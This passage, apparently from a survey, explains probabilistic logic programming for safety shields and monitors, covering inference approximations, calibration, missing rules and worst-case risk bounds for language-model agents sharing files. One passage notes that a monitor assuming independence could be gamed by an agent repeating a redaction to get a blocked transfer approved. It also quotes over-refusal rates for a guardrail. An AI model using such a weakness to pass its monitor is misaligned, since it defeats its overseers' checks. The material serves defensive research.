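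Sampling was nevertheless the fastest approximation she tested. Her program randomly sets a fact to true or false only when a proof needs it, so it skips most of the facts in a large network. On a network of about 150 links, sampling took at most 0.17 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 8.7 seconds for exact inference. On one with about 12,000 links, exact inference was infeasible, but sampling narrowed the interval to 0.01 in 33 seconds for one query and 61 seconds for another. She first had to rewrite the rule for paths, because the original version did not finish 1,000 samples in an hour. She could not use the Karp–Luby method on this network, because her program had not finished listing the proofs after 30 minutes.

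### Keeping only the likeliest proofs

A query is true if at least one of its proofs holds, and a few proofs often account for most of its probability. The k-best method finds the k most probable proofs and computes the probability that at least one of them holds. In an example by Kimmig, four paths with probabilities 0.72, 0.378, 0.32 and 0.168 connect two points. The best path alone gives 0.72, the best two 0.796, the best three 0.828, and all four the exact value of 0.831.

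Leaving out proofs can only lower the result, so the method underestimates the danger if the query is `crash` or `unsafe`. The two-ghost program has two proofs of a crash: the agent moves left into a ghost (probability 0.48) or right into a ghost (0.02). With k = 1, the method drops the second proof, and moving right looks perfectly safe although its true safety is 0.9. The error can be much larger. In the full Biomine network, the best path between two genes had a probability of 0.16, while the best 1,024 paths together gave 0.99.

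One way to make inference faster is to keep only the most likely proofs of `safe`, which gives a lower bound on the probability of safety. In the two-ghost program, the two most likely proofs are doing nothing (0.2) and moving right when there is no ghost there (0.18). Together they give 0.38, while the exact value is 0.5. This helps when there are many separate ways to be safe, but not when an action is safe only if ten hazards are all absent, because then there is a single long proof and nothing to leave out.

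Another remedy is to compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability. Kimmig's program searches for proofs and stops following any whose probability so far has fallen below a threshold. The complete proofs give the lower bound, and counting the abandoned ones as successes gives the upper bound. Suppose two points have a direct link with probability 0.9 and a detour over two links with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the search abandons the detour after its first link. The lower bound is 0.9, the upper bound is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, and the exact probability that the points are connected is 0.94. The program then lowers the threshold and repeats the search until the bounds are close enough.

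For a shield, the useful bound on danger is the upper one, which is also harder to compute. On the network with 150 links, the upper and lower bounds came within 0.01 of each other in 0.1 to 3.5 seconds. On the larger network, they stayed more than 0.2 apart for two of the three queries because the formula for the upper bound had grown to over 10 million partial proofs.

### Bounds that tighten with time

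An anytime method can stop at any moment and still return a valid answer, which suits a robot with a deadline. *Specialising Model Counting for Probabilistic Inference* (Dubray, 2025) describes the anytime solver Schlandals, which accepts ProbLog programs translated into its own language. Dubray writes that it is the first solver to return good lower and upper bounds on a weighted model count that it cannot compute exactly. Most other approximate counters give guarantees that hold only with a certain probability.

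The solver gets an upper bound by also adding up the weights of the assignments it finds that violate the formula, and subtracting that total from 1, the sum of all the weights. Suppose that, in the two-ghost program, the search has so far covered doing nothing (safe, 0.2), moving right without a ghost there (safe, 0.18) and moving left into a ghost (a crash, 0.48). The probability of safety is then at least 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 and at most 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The gap between the bounds is the unexplored 0.14. To close it quickly, Schlandals uses limited discrepancy search, which first follows the choice the solver ranks first at every branch, then allows one departure from it, then two, and so on.

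A shield with a threshold often doesn't need the exact probability that an action is safe. If it requires a probability of at least 0.95 and the upper bound has fallen to 0.9, it can reject the action and stop computing. If time runs out while the threshold lies between the lower and upper bounds, it can reject the action as a precaution.

Bounds work less well in a shield that reweights a policy, because reweighting depends on how the actions' safeties compare. Suppose an agent takes one of two actions with probability 0.5 each, and their true safeties are 0.95 and 0.6. The unshielded agent is safe with probability 0.775, and reweighting by the exact values raises this to 0.815. Now suppose the solver has so far found lower bounds of 0.5 for the first action and 0.6 for the second. Reweighting with these bounds favours the second action and lowers safety to 0.759, which is worse than using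 no shield, even though neither bound overstates an action's safety. A designer can avoid this by using bounds only to reject actions, or by reweighting only once the bounds are tight.

Dubray also covers partial compilation, which stores an unfinished search as a circuit. The rules alone decide which worlds are safe, so a circuit built from branches the solver has shown to be safe gives a lower bound on the probability of safety for any sensor readings. The designer can therefore build the circuit once. But the solver chose those branches for particular probabilities, so the bound may become loose when the readings change.

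### Interchangeable objects

Grounding makes a separate copy of each rule for every object, even if the objects are all alike. Lifted inference treats them as a group. *Probabilistic Theorem Proving* (Gogate and Domingos, 2016) gives an algorithm that works like a compiler but keeps the variables in the rules. If a problem splits into identical, independent parts, the algorithm solves one and raises the result to the power of the number of parts. When it has to branch on a property, it considers how many objects have that property, rather than each object in turn, and multiplies by the number of ways to choose that many objects.

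Consider 20 drones that each fly with probability 0.3. Any two of them are on conflicting routes with probability 0.02.

```
0.3::flies(D)       :- drone(D).
0.02::conflict(D,E) :- drone(D), drone(E), D @< E.
unsafe :- conflict(D,E), flies(D), flies(E).
```

The condition `D @< E` ensures that each pair appears only once. There are 20 + 190 = 210 probabilistic facts and 2<sup>210</sup> worlds. But if exactly k drones fly, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs in the air, whichever drones they are. Writing C(20,k) for the number of ways to choose k drones out of 20, this gives

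P(safe) = Σ<sub>k</sub> C(20,k) × 0.3<sup>k</sup> × 0.7<sup>20−k</sup> × 0.98<sup>k(k−1)/2</sup>.

This sum has 21 terms and comes to about 0.73. The sum is exact, so lifted inference loses no accuracy. ProbLog2 would not use this shortcut because it grounds the program first, and an ordinary compiler then treats the 190 conflicts as unrelated variables.

In a shield, the probabilities usually come from sensors and differ between objects. Gogate and Domingos give all objects with the same property a single weight, so their algorithm would have to split the drones into groups with equal readings. If every reading is different, each group contains only one drone.

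The saving survives if the readings give each drone its own probability of flying. The sum still works once its first three factors are replaced with the probability that exactly k drones fly, which takes a few hundred steps to compute by adding the drones one at a time. If the readings instead give each pair its own probability of conflict, the symmetry is lost because it matters which drones are in the air. In the special case where each conflict is either certain or impossible, the computation amounts to counting the groups of drones without a conflict, which is a #P-complete problem. A designer can restore the symmetry by giving every pair the highest of the 190 readings, which may overestimate the danger but never underestimates it.

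### Hardware and approximate circuits

Faster hardware leaves the answer unchanged, apart from rounding. The largest speed-up in the earlier KLay timings was about 7,000-fold, but that gain is fixed. The circuit for the Pac-Man shield grew 45-fold between three and four steps of look-ahead, and at that rate a 7,000-fold speed-up would allow two more steps in the same time.

Rounding can erase very small risks. Graphics cards often use numbers with about seven significant digits. At that precision, a safety probability of 0.99999999 rounds to exactly 1, so the computed risk is zero. Computing the probability of a crash directly avoids this, because the same format can represent 0.00000001.

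Another way to save time is to skip compilation and evaluate the formula as if its parts were independent. This method, called the product t-norm, takes time proportional to the length of the formula. In the earlier example with two cameras, it gives 0.036 instead of 0.109 for the probability that both fail, because it counts the fog as two separate events. The method therefore underestimates the danger most where hazards have a common cause. A refinement called semantic strengthening looks for the pairs of clauses that depend on each other most and compiles those exactly.

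Maene and colleagues compared such methods on 274 formulas from model-counting competitions and on 100 problems with traffic rules for self-driving cars. They measured how closely the direction of each approximate gradient matched that of the exact gradient, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Competition formulas | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples of worlds where the formula holds | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.96 |
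| Product t-norm | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Random sampling, 10,000 worlds | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Semantic strengthening | ran out of time on some | 0.90 |

The traffic rules are the closer match to a shield, and the product t-norm did well on them. A gradient that points in roughly the right direction is often good enough for training, but it is little evidence that the computed safety of an action is correct. Maene and colleagues tried to train with the fast approximations on 33 easier competition formulas, which an exact solver handles without trouble, and none worked reliably. The slower approximations, which need a solver to find satisfying assignments, did not quite match the speed of the exact compiler d4. It therefore makes sense to try exact compilation first.

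A neural network can also learn to predict the result of inference. Maene and colleagues list two such methods: Neural#DNF, which is limited to disjunctions of conjunctions, and A-NeSI, which accepts any formula. Both take time proportional to the number of clauses, but neither guarantees the accuracy of an individual answer. A network that is accurate on average may still be wrong for an unusual combination of sensor readings, which is when a shield matters most. If the network's training examples come from an exact circuit, the network is useful only if it is much faster than that circuit.

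### Learning to look ahead

The Pac-Man shield needed a lot of computation because its program had to describe several future steps. Ascari and colleagues' method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, keeps the one-step program and learns the long-term risk from experience. It evaluates options, which are behaviours that last several steps. An option consists of the states where it can start, a policy for its individual actions, and a probability β(s) of ending when it reaches state s. In their simulated city, the agent has four options, one for each direction, and each takes it to the next intersection.

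The safety of an option o in state s is the expected product of the safeties of its steps, P(safe|s<sub>t</sub>,a<sub>t</sub>), each of which comes from the ProbLog program. If an option takes three steps with safeties 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the whole option is safe with probability 0.72. Splitting off the first action a and the next state s′ gives a recursion:

P(safe|s,o) = E[ P(safe|s,a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe|s′,o) ) ].

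If the option ends in s′, only the first step counts. If it continues, the safety of the first step is multiplied by the safety of the rest. E stands for the average over the option's actions and the states they lead to. Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within a fixed number of steps N, this equation has exactly one solution, and applying the equation N times reaches it from any starting values.

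Computing the average would require a model of how the city behaves. The method instead keeps an estimate for each state and option, called a safety critic, and adjusts it after every observed step. If the current estimate is 0.5, the ProbLog program rates the step at 0.9, and the estimate for the next state is 0.8, then the target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.72 − 0.5) = 0.522. The agent chooses among options using the same reweighting formula as before, but with the critic's estimates instead of the one-step safeties.

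Ascari and colleagues tested a pretrained critic and one trained alongside the policy. On the larger map, eight pedestrians and the military zone force the agent into a long detour during school hours. The smaller map, the one with inertia, has three pedestrians. The table shows how much each critic reduced violations over 500,000 steps, compared with other methods.

| Compared with | Map | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained along the way |
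|---|---|---|---|
| Options without a shield | larger | near-zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Options with an automatically adjusted penalty | larger | near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Options with an automatically adjusted penalty | smaller | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Options with a fixed penalty | smaller | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| One-step ProbLog shield | smaller | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

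In tuning runs on the larger map, the method with the adjusted penalty had about 770 violations, so an 83% reduction would leave about 130. The one-step shield had few violations there, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. Agents with a fixed penalty of any size didn't reach it either.

The two versions differ because the critic has to see violations before it can predict them, whereas a one-step shield detects a pedestrian in the next cell from the start. The critic needs to see violations because the sensors in these experiments are noise-free and the rules are correct, so the program rates each executed step 0 if the agent has just broken a rule and 1 otherwise. Training the critic beforehand moves these violations into an earlier phase, which is fine in a simulator but not in a real city. The reported totals appear to leave out the violations from that phase.

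The method avoids a lot of inference because learning the critic needs no ProbLog computation beyond the one-step safeties. On a laptop, 100,000 training steps on the larger map took 100 seconds without a shield, 182 with the one-step shield, 156 with a neural critic that learned during training, and 104 with a critic trained beforehand. The one-step shield therefore added about 0.8 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.2 on the smaller map, where its program has half as many sensors.

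In exchange, the number of states matters again. In its simplest form, the critic is a table with one entry for each combination of cell, option and school-time value, which gives 4,232 entries for the smaller map and 14,792 for the larger one. The ProbLog rules would work unchanged in a new city, but the critic would need retraining from scratch.

Several assumptions limit what the results show. The designer supplies the options, and the agent commits to one until the next intersection. If a pedestrian stepped into the road halfway, a shield that acts only at intersections could not respond. The critic also does not evaluate what happens after the option ends, so it can approve a safe drive into a dead end. The product formula assumes that, given the states and actions, each step is safe or unsafe independently of the others. If a faulty sensor reports the same obstacle with probability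 0.1 at five steps in a row, the formula gives a safety of 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59. But if the obstacle is either real at all five steps or at none, the safety is 0.9. The experiments use perfect sensors, so they do not test this problem.

### Shields from a model of the environment

With a model of how the environment changes, a shield can compute long-term risk instead of learning it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, first watch how the other agents move on small maps and turn the observed frequencies into probabilities. They combine these with the map of interest and use a model checker, a program that analyses all states of a model, to find the lowest achievable risk after each action. The shield stores these risks in a table and allows an action if

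δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 1%, the limit is 2%, and if it has a risk of 40%, the limit is 80%. The agent therefore always has something it can do, but the total risk has no fixed limit. If a completely safe action exists, the rule forbids every action with any risk at all.

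The model leaves out everything that affects only the reward, such as which passengers a taxi has already picked up. In the experiments, this made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. It must still include the positions of all agents and whose turn it is. With 100 locations and three other agents, that makes 100<sup>4</sup> × 4 = 400 million states, and each further agent multiplies the number by more than 100.

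Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total risk by giving the agent a risk budget. The designer must know the probabilities of all transitions that matter for safety. The method first computes, for every state, an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. A guarantee needs an upper bound, but the usual algorithm approaches this risk from below, so the method uses variants that also bound it from above. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to every state that action might lead to. The average of the new budgets must not exceed the current one, and no budget may be smaller than the bound for its state.

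Suppose the agent has a budget of 10% and takes an action that leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. The bound is 2% for the first room and 6% for the second. The agent may assign 14% to the first room and 6% to the second, because the average is 10%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses only by the current state and budget stays within the initial limit during and after training. They also show that the best policy under these conditions comes close to the best safe policy. An initial limit of 10% still permits an accident in one episode in ten.

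This is compatible with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues. In their example with two rooms, the shield failed because it had no information about whether the agent would also have chosen the fatal action in the other room. An agent with a budget has to commit itself in advance, which gives the shield that information. With a limit of 50%, the agent can assign 100% to one room and nothing to the other, or 50% to each. However, the learning algorithm has to handle the budgets as part of its states and actions.

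Heck and colleagues look for the best possible shield without such commitments. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a record of what the agent has tried to do. For each attempted choice, it computes the highest risk that any policy could reach if that choice were also allowed, and permits the choice if this risk is within the limit. The permissions therefore depend on the order of the record. In the two-room example, the shield would permit the fatal action in whichever room comes first and block it in the other. The shield can add permissions between episodes, but Heck and colleagues prove that updating it during an episode can break the guarantee.

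They tested this on a delivery drone that would crash with probability 24% without a shield. With a limit of 20%, a shield that allowed only the safest actions left 21% of the drone's choices unchanged. The new shield left 66% unchanged, with a crash probability of 20%. A variant of the shield by Jansen and colleagues, which limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio, allowed every action and so exceeded the limit.

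These guarantees all depend on the probabilities in the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the case where the designer must estimate them. If 50 out of 1,000 observed flights met a gust of wind, the estimate is 5%, but the true probability could plausibly be between 3.6% and 6.4%. The method keeps such a range for each transition and builds a shield that is safe for every value in it. The shield then meets the safety limit with the same confidence that the ranges contain the true probabilities. In the experiments, existing shields that used single estimates could violate the limit.

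| Shield | What the designer must supply | What makes it expensive | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | a map and observations of the other agents | number of locations and agents | each action's risk is within a factor of the lowest; no limit on the total |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | all transition probabilities that affect safety | number of states; learning to divide the budget | total risk stays within the limit |
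| Heck and colleagues | the full model and a record of choices | number of states and recorded choices | total risk stays within the limit, but the shield blocks some safe policies |
| *Robust Shielding* | observed transitions | number of observations needed for narrow ranges | total risk stays within the limit, with a stated confidence |
| Ascari and colleagues | one-step rules, sensors and options | experience needed to train the critic | none for the learned estimates |

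The number of states in such a model depends mostly on how many things move. The critic of Ascari and colleagues receives only the agent's position and whether it is school time, which suggests that the pedestrians in their city stand still. If so, a full model of the larger map would have 3,698 states, and a model of the smaller map, which would also include the agent's last action, would have 5,290. Heck and colleagues handled a model with 87,000 states, so a model-based shield could probably have computed the exact risks on both maps, which would have been an informative comparison. But if the eight pedestrians on the larger map could walk anywhere, the model would have more than 10<sup>29</sup> states, while the one-step ProbLog program would stay the same.

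## When the computed safety probability is wrong

Exact inference correctly computes the probability that the program defines, but the program may not match the world. Rules may be missing, sensors may report wrong probabilities, and facts that the program treats as independent may depend on each other. The circuit then returns a wrong probability, with no sign of the error in its output.

### Hazards without a rule

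Most shield programs have a line like `safe :- \+ crash`, so a hazard without a rule counts as safe. Suppose the designer of the two-ghost program forgets the rule `crash :- act(left), ghost(left)`. The sensor still reports a ghost on the left with probability 0.8, but no rule uses the reading, so moving left has a computed safety probability of 1.

| Action | Old probability | Computed safety | New probability | Real safety |
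|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.204 | 1 |
| left | 0.6 | 1 | 0.612 | 0.2 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.184 | 0.9 |

The program gives the shielded agent a 0.98 probability of being safe. The true probability is 0.492, slightly less than the 0.5 it would be without a shield. The shield shifted probability away from moving right, where the program includes a hazard, and gave some of it to moving left, where the program includes none. The proof that shielding never lowers safety holds only for the probabilities the program computes. Training makes the problem worse, because the safety gradient is computed as if moving left were no riskier than doing nothing.

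Testing may not reveal such an omission. If the designer forgets the rule for the right-hand ghost instead, the shielded agent's real safety is 0.777, slightly higher than the 0.772 it had with the complete program. The agent moves right more often than it should, but this lowers its safety by less than moving left less often raises it.

The Car Racing shield by Yang and colleagues has gaps of this kind. It declares a sensor for grass in front of the car, but no rule uses it, so accelerating towards grass straight ahead counts as safe if both sides are clear. Its two rules apply only when there is grass on exactly one side. If the left and right sensors both read 0.5, accelerating has a risk of 0.5. If both readings rise to 0.9, the risk falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This may be deliberate, for example to let a car that has already left the track drive on, but a reader of the program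 would have to guess the reason.

A designer can reverse the default by listing what is safe:

```
safe :- act(dn).
safe :- act(left),  \+ ghost(left).
safe :- act(right), \+ ghost(right).
```

Without the second line, moving left has a safety of 0, so the agent never does it and the designer will probably notice. This default protects against forgotten actions but not forgotten hazards. If there is lava on the left and nobody thought of lava, the second line still makes the move count as safe.

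### Who writes the rules

Chatterji and Acar list reliance on experts as one limitation of their method. They note that writing safety rules in advance is straightforward for simple environments but becomes complex in dynamic, real-world ones, and that hand-written rules may contain biases or vague definitions.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the level of detail matters. Its guardrail checks a language model's answers, using a ProbLog program that describes when an answer is harmful and when a refusal is unnecessary. A language model reads the user's request and a draft answer and estimates the probability of each basic statement, such as "the request is harmful". ProbLog then computes the probability that each rule applies, and if any of these exceeds 0.5, the model revises its answer.

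They wrote four versions of the program with help from GPT-5.5, checked them by hand and tested them on 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests. With 4 basic statements, the system gave harmful help in 2.0% of the harmful cases and refused or needlessly restricted its answer in 16.4% of the harmless ones. With 16 statements the rates were 0.5% and 14.4%, and with 24 they did not improve further. These differences are small, amounting to three harmful answers and five refusals or restricted answers. Without any guardrail, the model gave harmful help in 22.0% of the harmful cases, so even the 4-statement program prevented most of it.

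Software can also help to find gaps in the rules. *NOMOS (2026)* translates written guidelines into rules that block an agent's tool calls, and records the sentence each rule came from. For example, one rule stops an airline's agent from changing the flights on a basic-economy booking. Because each rule's source is recorded, a reviewer can look for sentences that no rule covers, but this check can't reveal hazards that the guidelines omit.

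### Sensor probabilities

A sensor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that a ghost is present in 10% of the cases where it reports 0.1. ProbLog uses the reported probabilities as if they were calibrated. If the left sensor in the two-ghost program reads 0.1 when 0.8 would be right, the computed safety of moving left is 0.9 instead of 0.2. Small errors can also add up. Suppose an action is safe only if ten cells are empty, and each contains a ghost with probability 0.02. If the sensors report 0.01 for each cell, the computed risk is 9.6%, but the real risk is 18.3%.

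High accuracy does not imply good calibration. Accuracy measures how often a reading falls on the correct side of 0.5. A sensor that reports 0.0001 for every cell it classifies as empty, and is wrong about one such cell in a hundred, is 99% accurate on those cells but understates the risk a hundredfold.

Yang and colleagues trained their sensor networks until accuracy exceeded 99% on 100 test images. Even a network that made no errors on 100 independent tests could, at 95% confidence, have an error rate of 3%. The images also came from randomly generated scenes, and a network can be less accurate on real scenes that look different.

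Training a sensor through the program can make it overconfident. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that common training objectives have this effect on networks whose outputs are independent given the input. Suppose the designer knows that exactly one of two cells contains a ghost, but the image does not show which. If the network outputs p and q for the two cells, the program computes the probability of exactly one ghost as

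p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

When the network can't tell which of the two cells holds the ghost, it should predict p = q = 0.5, but this gives "exactly one ghost" a probability of 0.5. Predicting with certainty that the ghost is in one cell and not the other gives 1, so training pushes the network to pick a cell. An annotated disjunction avoids this because it can give each cell a probability of 0.5 and still guarantee exactly one ghost. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* makes the general point that independent predictions are a limitation of a particular model, not of the language. Yang and colleagues did not have this problem because their networks stayed fixed while the agent learned.

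In the guardrail of Chatterji and colleagues, a language model is the sensor. For each statement, the system reads off the probabilities q<sub>T</sub> and q<sub>F</sub> that the model's next word is "True" or "False", and uses

p = q<sub>T</sub> / (q<sub>T</sub> + q<sub>F</sub>).

If the model assigns a probability of 3% to "True", 1% to "False" and 96% to other words, ProbLog receives a probability of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. This formula doesn't ensure that statements given a probability of 0.75 are true 75% of the time.

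### An agent that shares files

Language models increasingly act as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages, and researchers have begun to check these actions with logical rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems (2026)* uses Datalog, a relative of Prolog whose evaluation always terminates on a finite set of facts. The paper's rules are deterministic, so an uncertain fact has to be rounded to true or false before the rules are applied.

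*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how rounding probabilities to true or false can hide a risk. An agent is about to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of containing confidential information and the second a 0.25 probability. With a cut-off of 0.5, both count as harmless. But if the two are independent, the probability that at least one contains confidential information is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59.

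The guardrail of Chatterji and colleagues would also miss this if each message had its own rule, because it acts only on the most probable violation, which here has probability 0.45. They chose this so that many weak suspicions in a detailed program would not add up to an alarm. But the result is accurate only if the suspicions overlap completely, which is the most optimistic assumption.

ProbLog would compute 0.59, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues object to the independence assumption behind that number. In their main example, an agent removes confidential data from file a with a redaction tool, appends the result to file b, copies the combined file and sends it to a supplier. Written in ProbLog, the rules for tracking confidential data are:

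```
0.9::sensitive(a).  0.2::sensitive(b).
0.1::redact_fail.
sensitive(i1)  :- sensitive(a), redact_fail.
sensitive(i2)  :- sensitive(i1).
sensitive(i2)  :- sensitive(b).
sensitive(res) :- sensitive(i2).
```

If the three facts are independent, the redacted file i1 is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the file that leaves the company is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

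Nothing guarantees that these events are independent. The tool may fail precisely on the kind of data in file a, in which case i1 is sensitive with probability 0.1. If, in addition, b is never sensitive when i1 is, the total risk is 0.3. A monitor that blocks transfers with a risk of 0.3 or more would block this one if it used the worst-case risk, but allow it if it assumed independence. Dependence could also lower the risk, to 0.2 if the tool fails only when a contains nothing confidential.

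The difference is much larger when an agent redacts the same file twice. If the tool fails with probability p because it misses a certain kind of data, it will miss that data again on the second run, so the probability that confidential data survives is still p. A program that treats the two failures as independent computes p² instead. With p = 0.1, it computes 0.01 instead of 0.1, and a third run would reduce the computed risk to 0.001. An agent whose transfer has been blocked could therefore get it approved by repeating the redaction, even though this removes nothing more.

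ProbLog does not force this error. As with the gusts of wind in the drone example, if both runs share a single fact `redact_fail` with probability p, the probability that both fail is p. If each run has its own fact, it is p². Sharing the fact makes the runs always fail together, while separate facts make their failures independent, and the truth is often in between.

### Computing the worst case

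Solko-Breslin and colleagues drop the assumption and look for the highest risk compatible with the individual probabilities. They treat the probability of each world as an unknown. These probabilities must not be negative, must add up to 1 and must reproduce the given probability of each fact. Among the distributions that meet these conditions, they choose one that gives the highest total probability to the worlds in which data leaks. The conditions and the total are linear in the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The table compares a solution for the file example with the distribution ProbLog uses.

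| a sensitive | b sensitive | redaction fails | Independent | Worst case | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.018 | 0 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.162 | 0.2 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.072 | 0.1 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.648 | 0.6 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.002 | 0 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0.018 | 0 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 0.008 | 0 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.072 | 0.1 | no |

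The method also accepts ranges instead of exact probabilities, which is useful when an engineer has measured a tool's failure rate. For example, if a redaction tool failed in 5 of 100 tests, a standard confidence bound puts its failure rate at no more than about 10%.

The linear program doubles in size with every additional fact. To keep checks fast, Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a semidefinite program that uses only the probability of each statement and the probability that each pair of statements is true together. For 100 statements, that is 5,151 numbers instead of 2<sup>100</sup>. These are enough to express the rules as equations. If c holds when a and b both hold, then P(c) = P(a and b). If c holds when at least one of them does, then P(c) = P(a) + P(b) − P(a and b). Helper statements split longer rules into rules with at most two inputs.

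The program arranges these numbers in a matrix, with a first row and column for the single probabilities. For numbers that come from a real distribution, this matrix has a special property. Treat each statement x<sub>i</sub> as 1 if true and 0 if false, and choose any weights c<sub>0</sub>, c<sub>1</sub>, and so on. The average of

(c<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>)²

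cannot be negative, because it is the average of a square. A matrix that passes this test for all weights is positive semidefinite, and solvers can search through such matrices in polynomial time.

The bound is never below the true worst-case risk, because every distribution that fits the facts yields a matrix that meets all the conditions, and the search therefore includes the worst one. So if the bound is below the threshold, the worst-case risk is too. The search also includes matrices that correspond to no distribution, so the bound can be too high, and the monitor may block a harmless action.

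The printed conditions allow many such impossible matrices. In the file example, they allow a probability of 0.18 that a is sensitive and the redaction fails, although the redaction fails with a probability of only 0.1. They also allow a negative probability that i1 and b are both sensitive. Together, these values raise the bound on the probability of a leak from 0.3 to about 0.5. Requiring that no joint probability be negative or exceed the probability of either event alone would return the bound to 0.3 and keep it sound. The good benchmark results suggest that the software includes a similar requirement.

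Even the exact worst case becomes useless if an agent combines many files. If twenty files are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one is sensitive could be 1, because there might always be exactly one sensitive file among them. If the files were independent, it would be 0.64. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this drift towards 1 is the main limitation of their approach.

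### When some correlations are known

A programmer can narrow the range by adding what they know about the dependence. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) presents Praline, a language in which the programmer can list facts that may be correlated and give conditional probabilities for some of them. In one example, two routes lead through a network, and three of its links are correlated. The program states, for instance, that one link exists with probability 0.8 if another does. The stated probabilities do not determine the full distribution, so Praline returns a range for the probability of a connection, 0.34 to 0.42.

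Treating the links as independent gives about 0.42, the top of the range. That is cautious if the connection is a danger but optimistic if it is an escape route. In a made-up medical example by Wang and colleagues, assuming independence gives a 0.07% probability of heart disease in a patient with chest pain, while the correct range is 1.5% to 2.1%.

Praline needs 2<sup>n</sup> unknowns for each group of n correlated facts. The groups are independent, so their probabilities multiply, which makes the optimisation problem nonlinear. To handle larger programs, Praline first works out which statements are positively or negatively correlated and computes a rough range from simple inequalities. It then tightens both ends with a constraint solver until they are within a chosen distance of the exact values. In the network example, the rough range is 0.288 to 0.467, and the final range is 0.338 to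 0.417.

### What the benchmarks measure

Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared their semidefinite program with Praline and two simpler methods. One draws 10,000 random worlds, assuming the facts are independent, and the other rounds each fact to true or false. The table shows results for sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark, each ending with an attempt to share a file. The first number is the share of unsafe transfers the method blocked. The second is the share of blocked transfers that were unsafe.

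| Method | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.5 | Risk limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Praline | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Sampling with independence | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Rounding each fact | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.97 |

The semidefinite program took 221 milliseconds on average and Praline took 1,015. On ATBench, a collection of tool-using agents' action sequences, the semidefinite program took 303 milliseconds and Praline took 7,227. Praline was faster on a third set of tasks, which concerned information leaks in cryptographic software, taking 330 milliseconds compared with 1,927 for the semidefinite program.

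These results do not show that assuming independence lets real leaks through. A transfer counted as unsafe if its worst-case risk, computed with the linear program, exceeded the limit. A method that assumes independence will miss some of these transfers by definition, even where the assumption is true. The probabilities were random numbers, and the tests on agents left out every task with more than 12 facts and rules because the linear program was too slow on those tasks.

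Much of the gap also arises because the sampling method drew each fact's probability from anywhere in its range, while the worst case uses the upper end. In a second experiment on the same tasks, Solko-Breslin and colleagues used the upper end in the sampling method too. The share of unsafe transfers it blocked rose from 0.60 to 0.96 at the lowest limit, from 0.70 to 0.83 at the middle one and from 0.64 to 0.94 at the highest. A ProbLog user with uncertain sensor readings can make the same correction by entering the highest plausible probability for each hazard.

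The second experiment also showed that assuming independence can exaggerate risk. If five files are copies of one document that is sensitive with probability 0.1, the merged file is also sensitive with probability 0.1, but assuming independence gives 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.41. When all input files were positively correlated, only 61% of the transfers that the sampling method blocked at the lowest limit were unsafe. This result must rest on a stronger notion of correlation than the paper's formula, which only requires files to be sensitive together at least as often as independent ones. That formula still allows independence, so the worst case could not be lower than the independent estimate.

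Two assumptions behind the method matter more in practice than the choice of solver. The first is that attackers cannot make the tools fail, but a document written to fool the classifier would do that. The second is that someone has specified how each command passes on confidential data. This is easy for copying a file but hard for scripts that an agent writes itself, so the problem of missing rules arises here too.

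### Shared causes in ProbLog

A ProbLog user who knows why facts are correlated can put the reason into the program. For the tool that redacts a file twice, this could be:

```
run(1).  run(2).
0.08::blind_spot.
0.022::slip(N) :- run(N).
fail(N) :- run(N), blind_spot.
fail(N) :- slip(N).
leak :- fail(1), fail(2).
```

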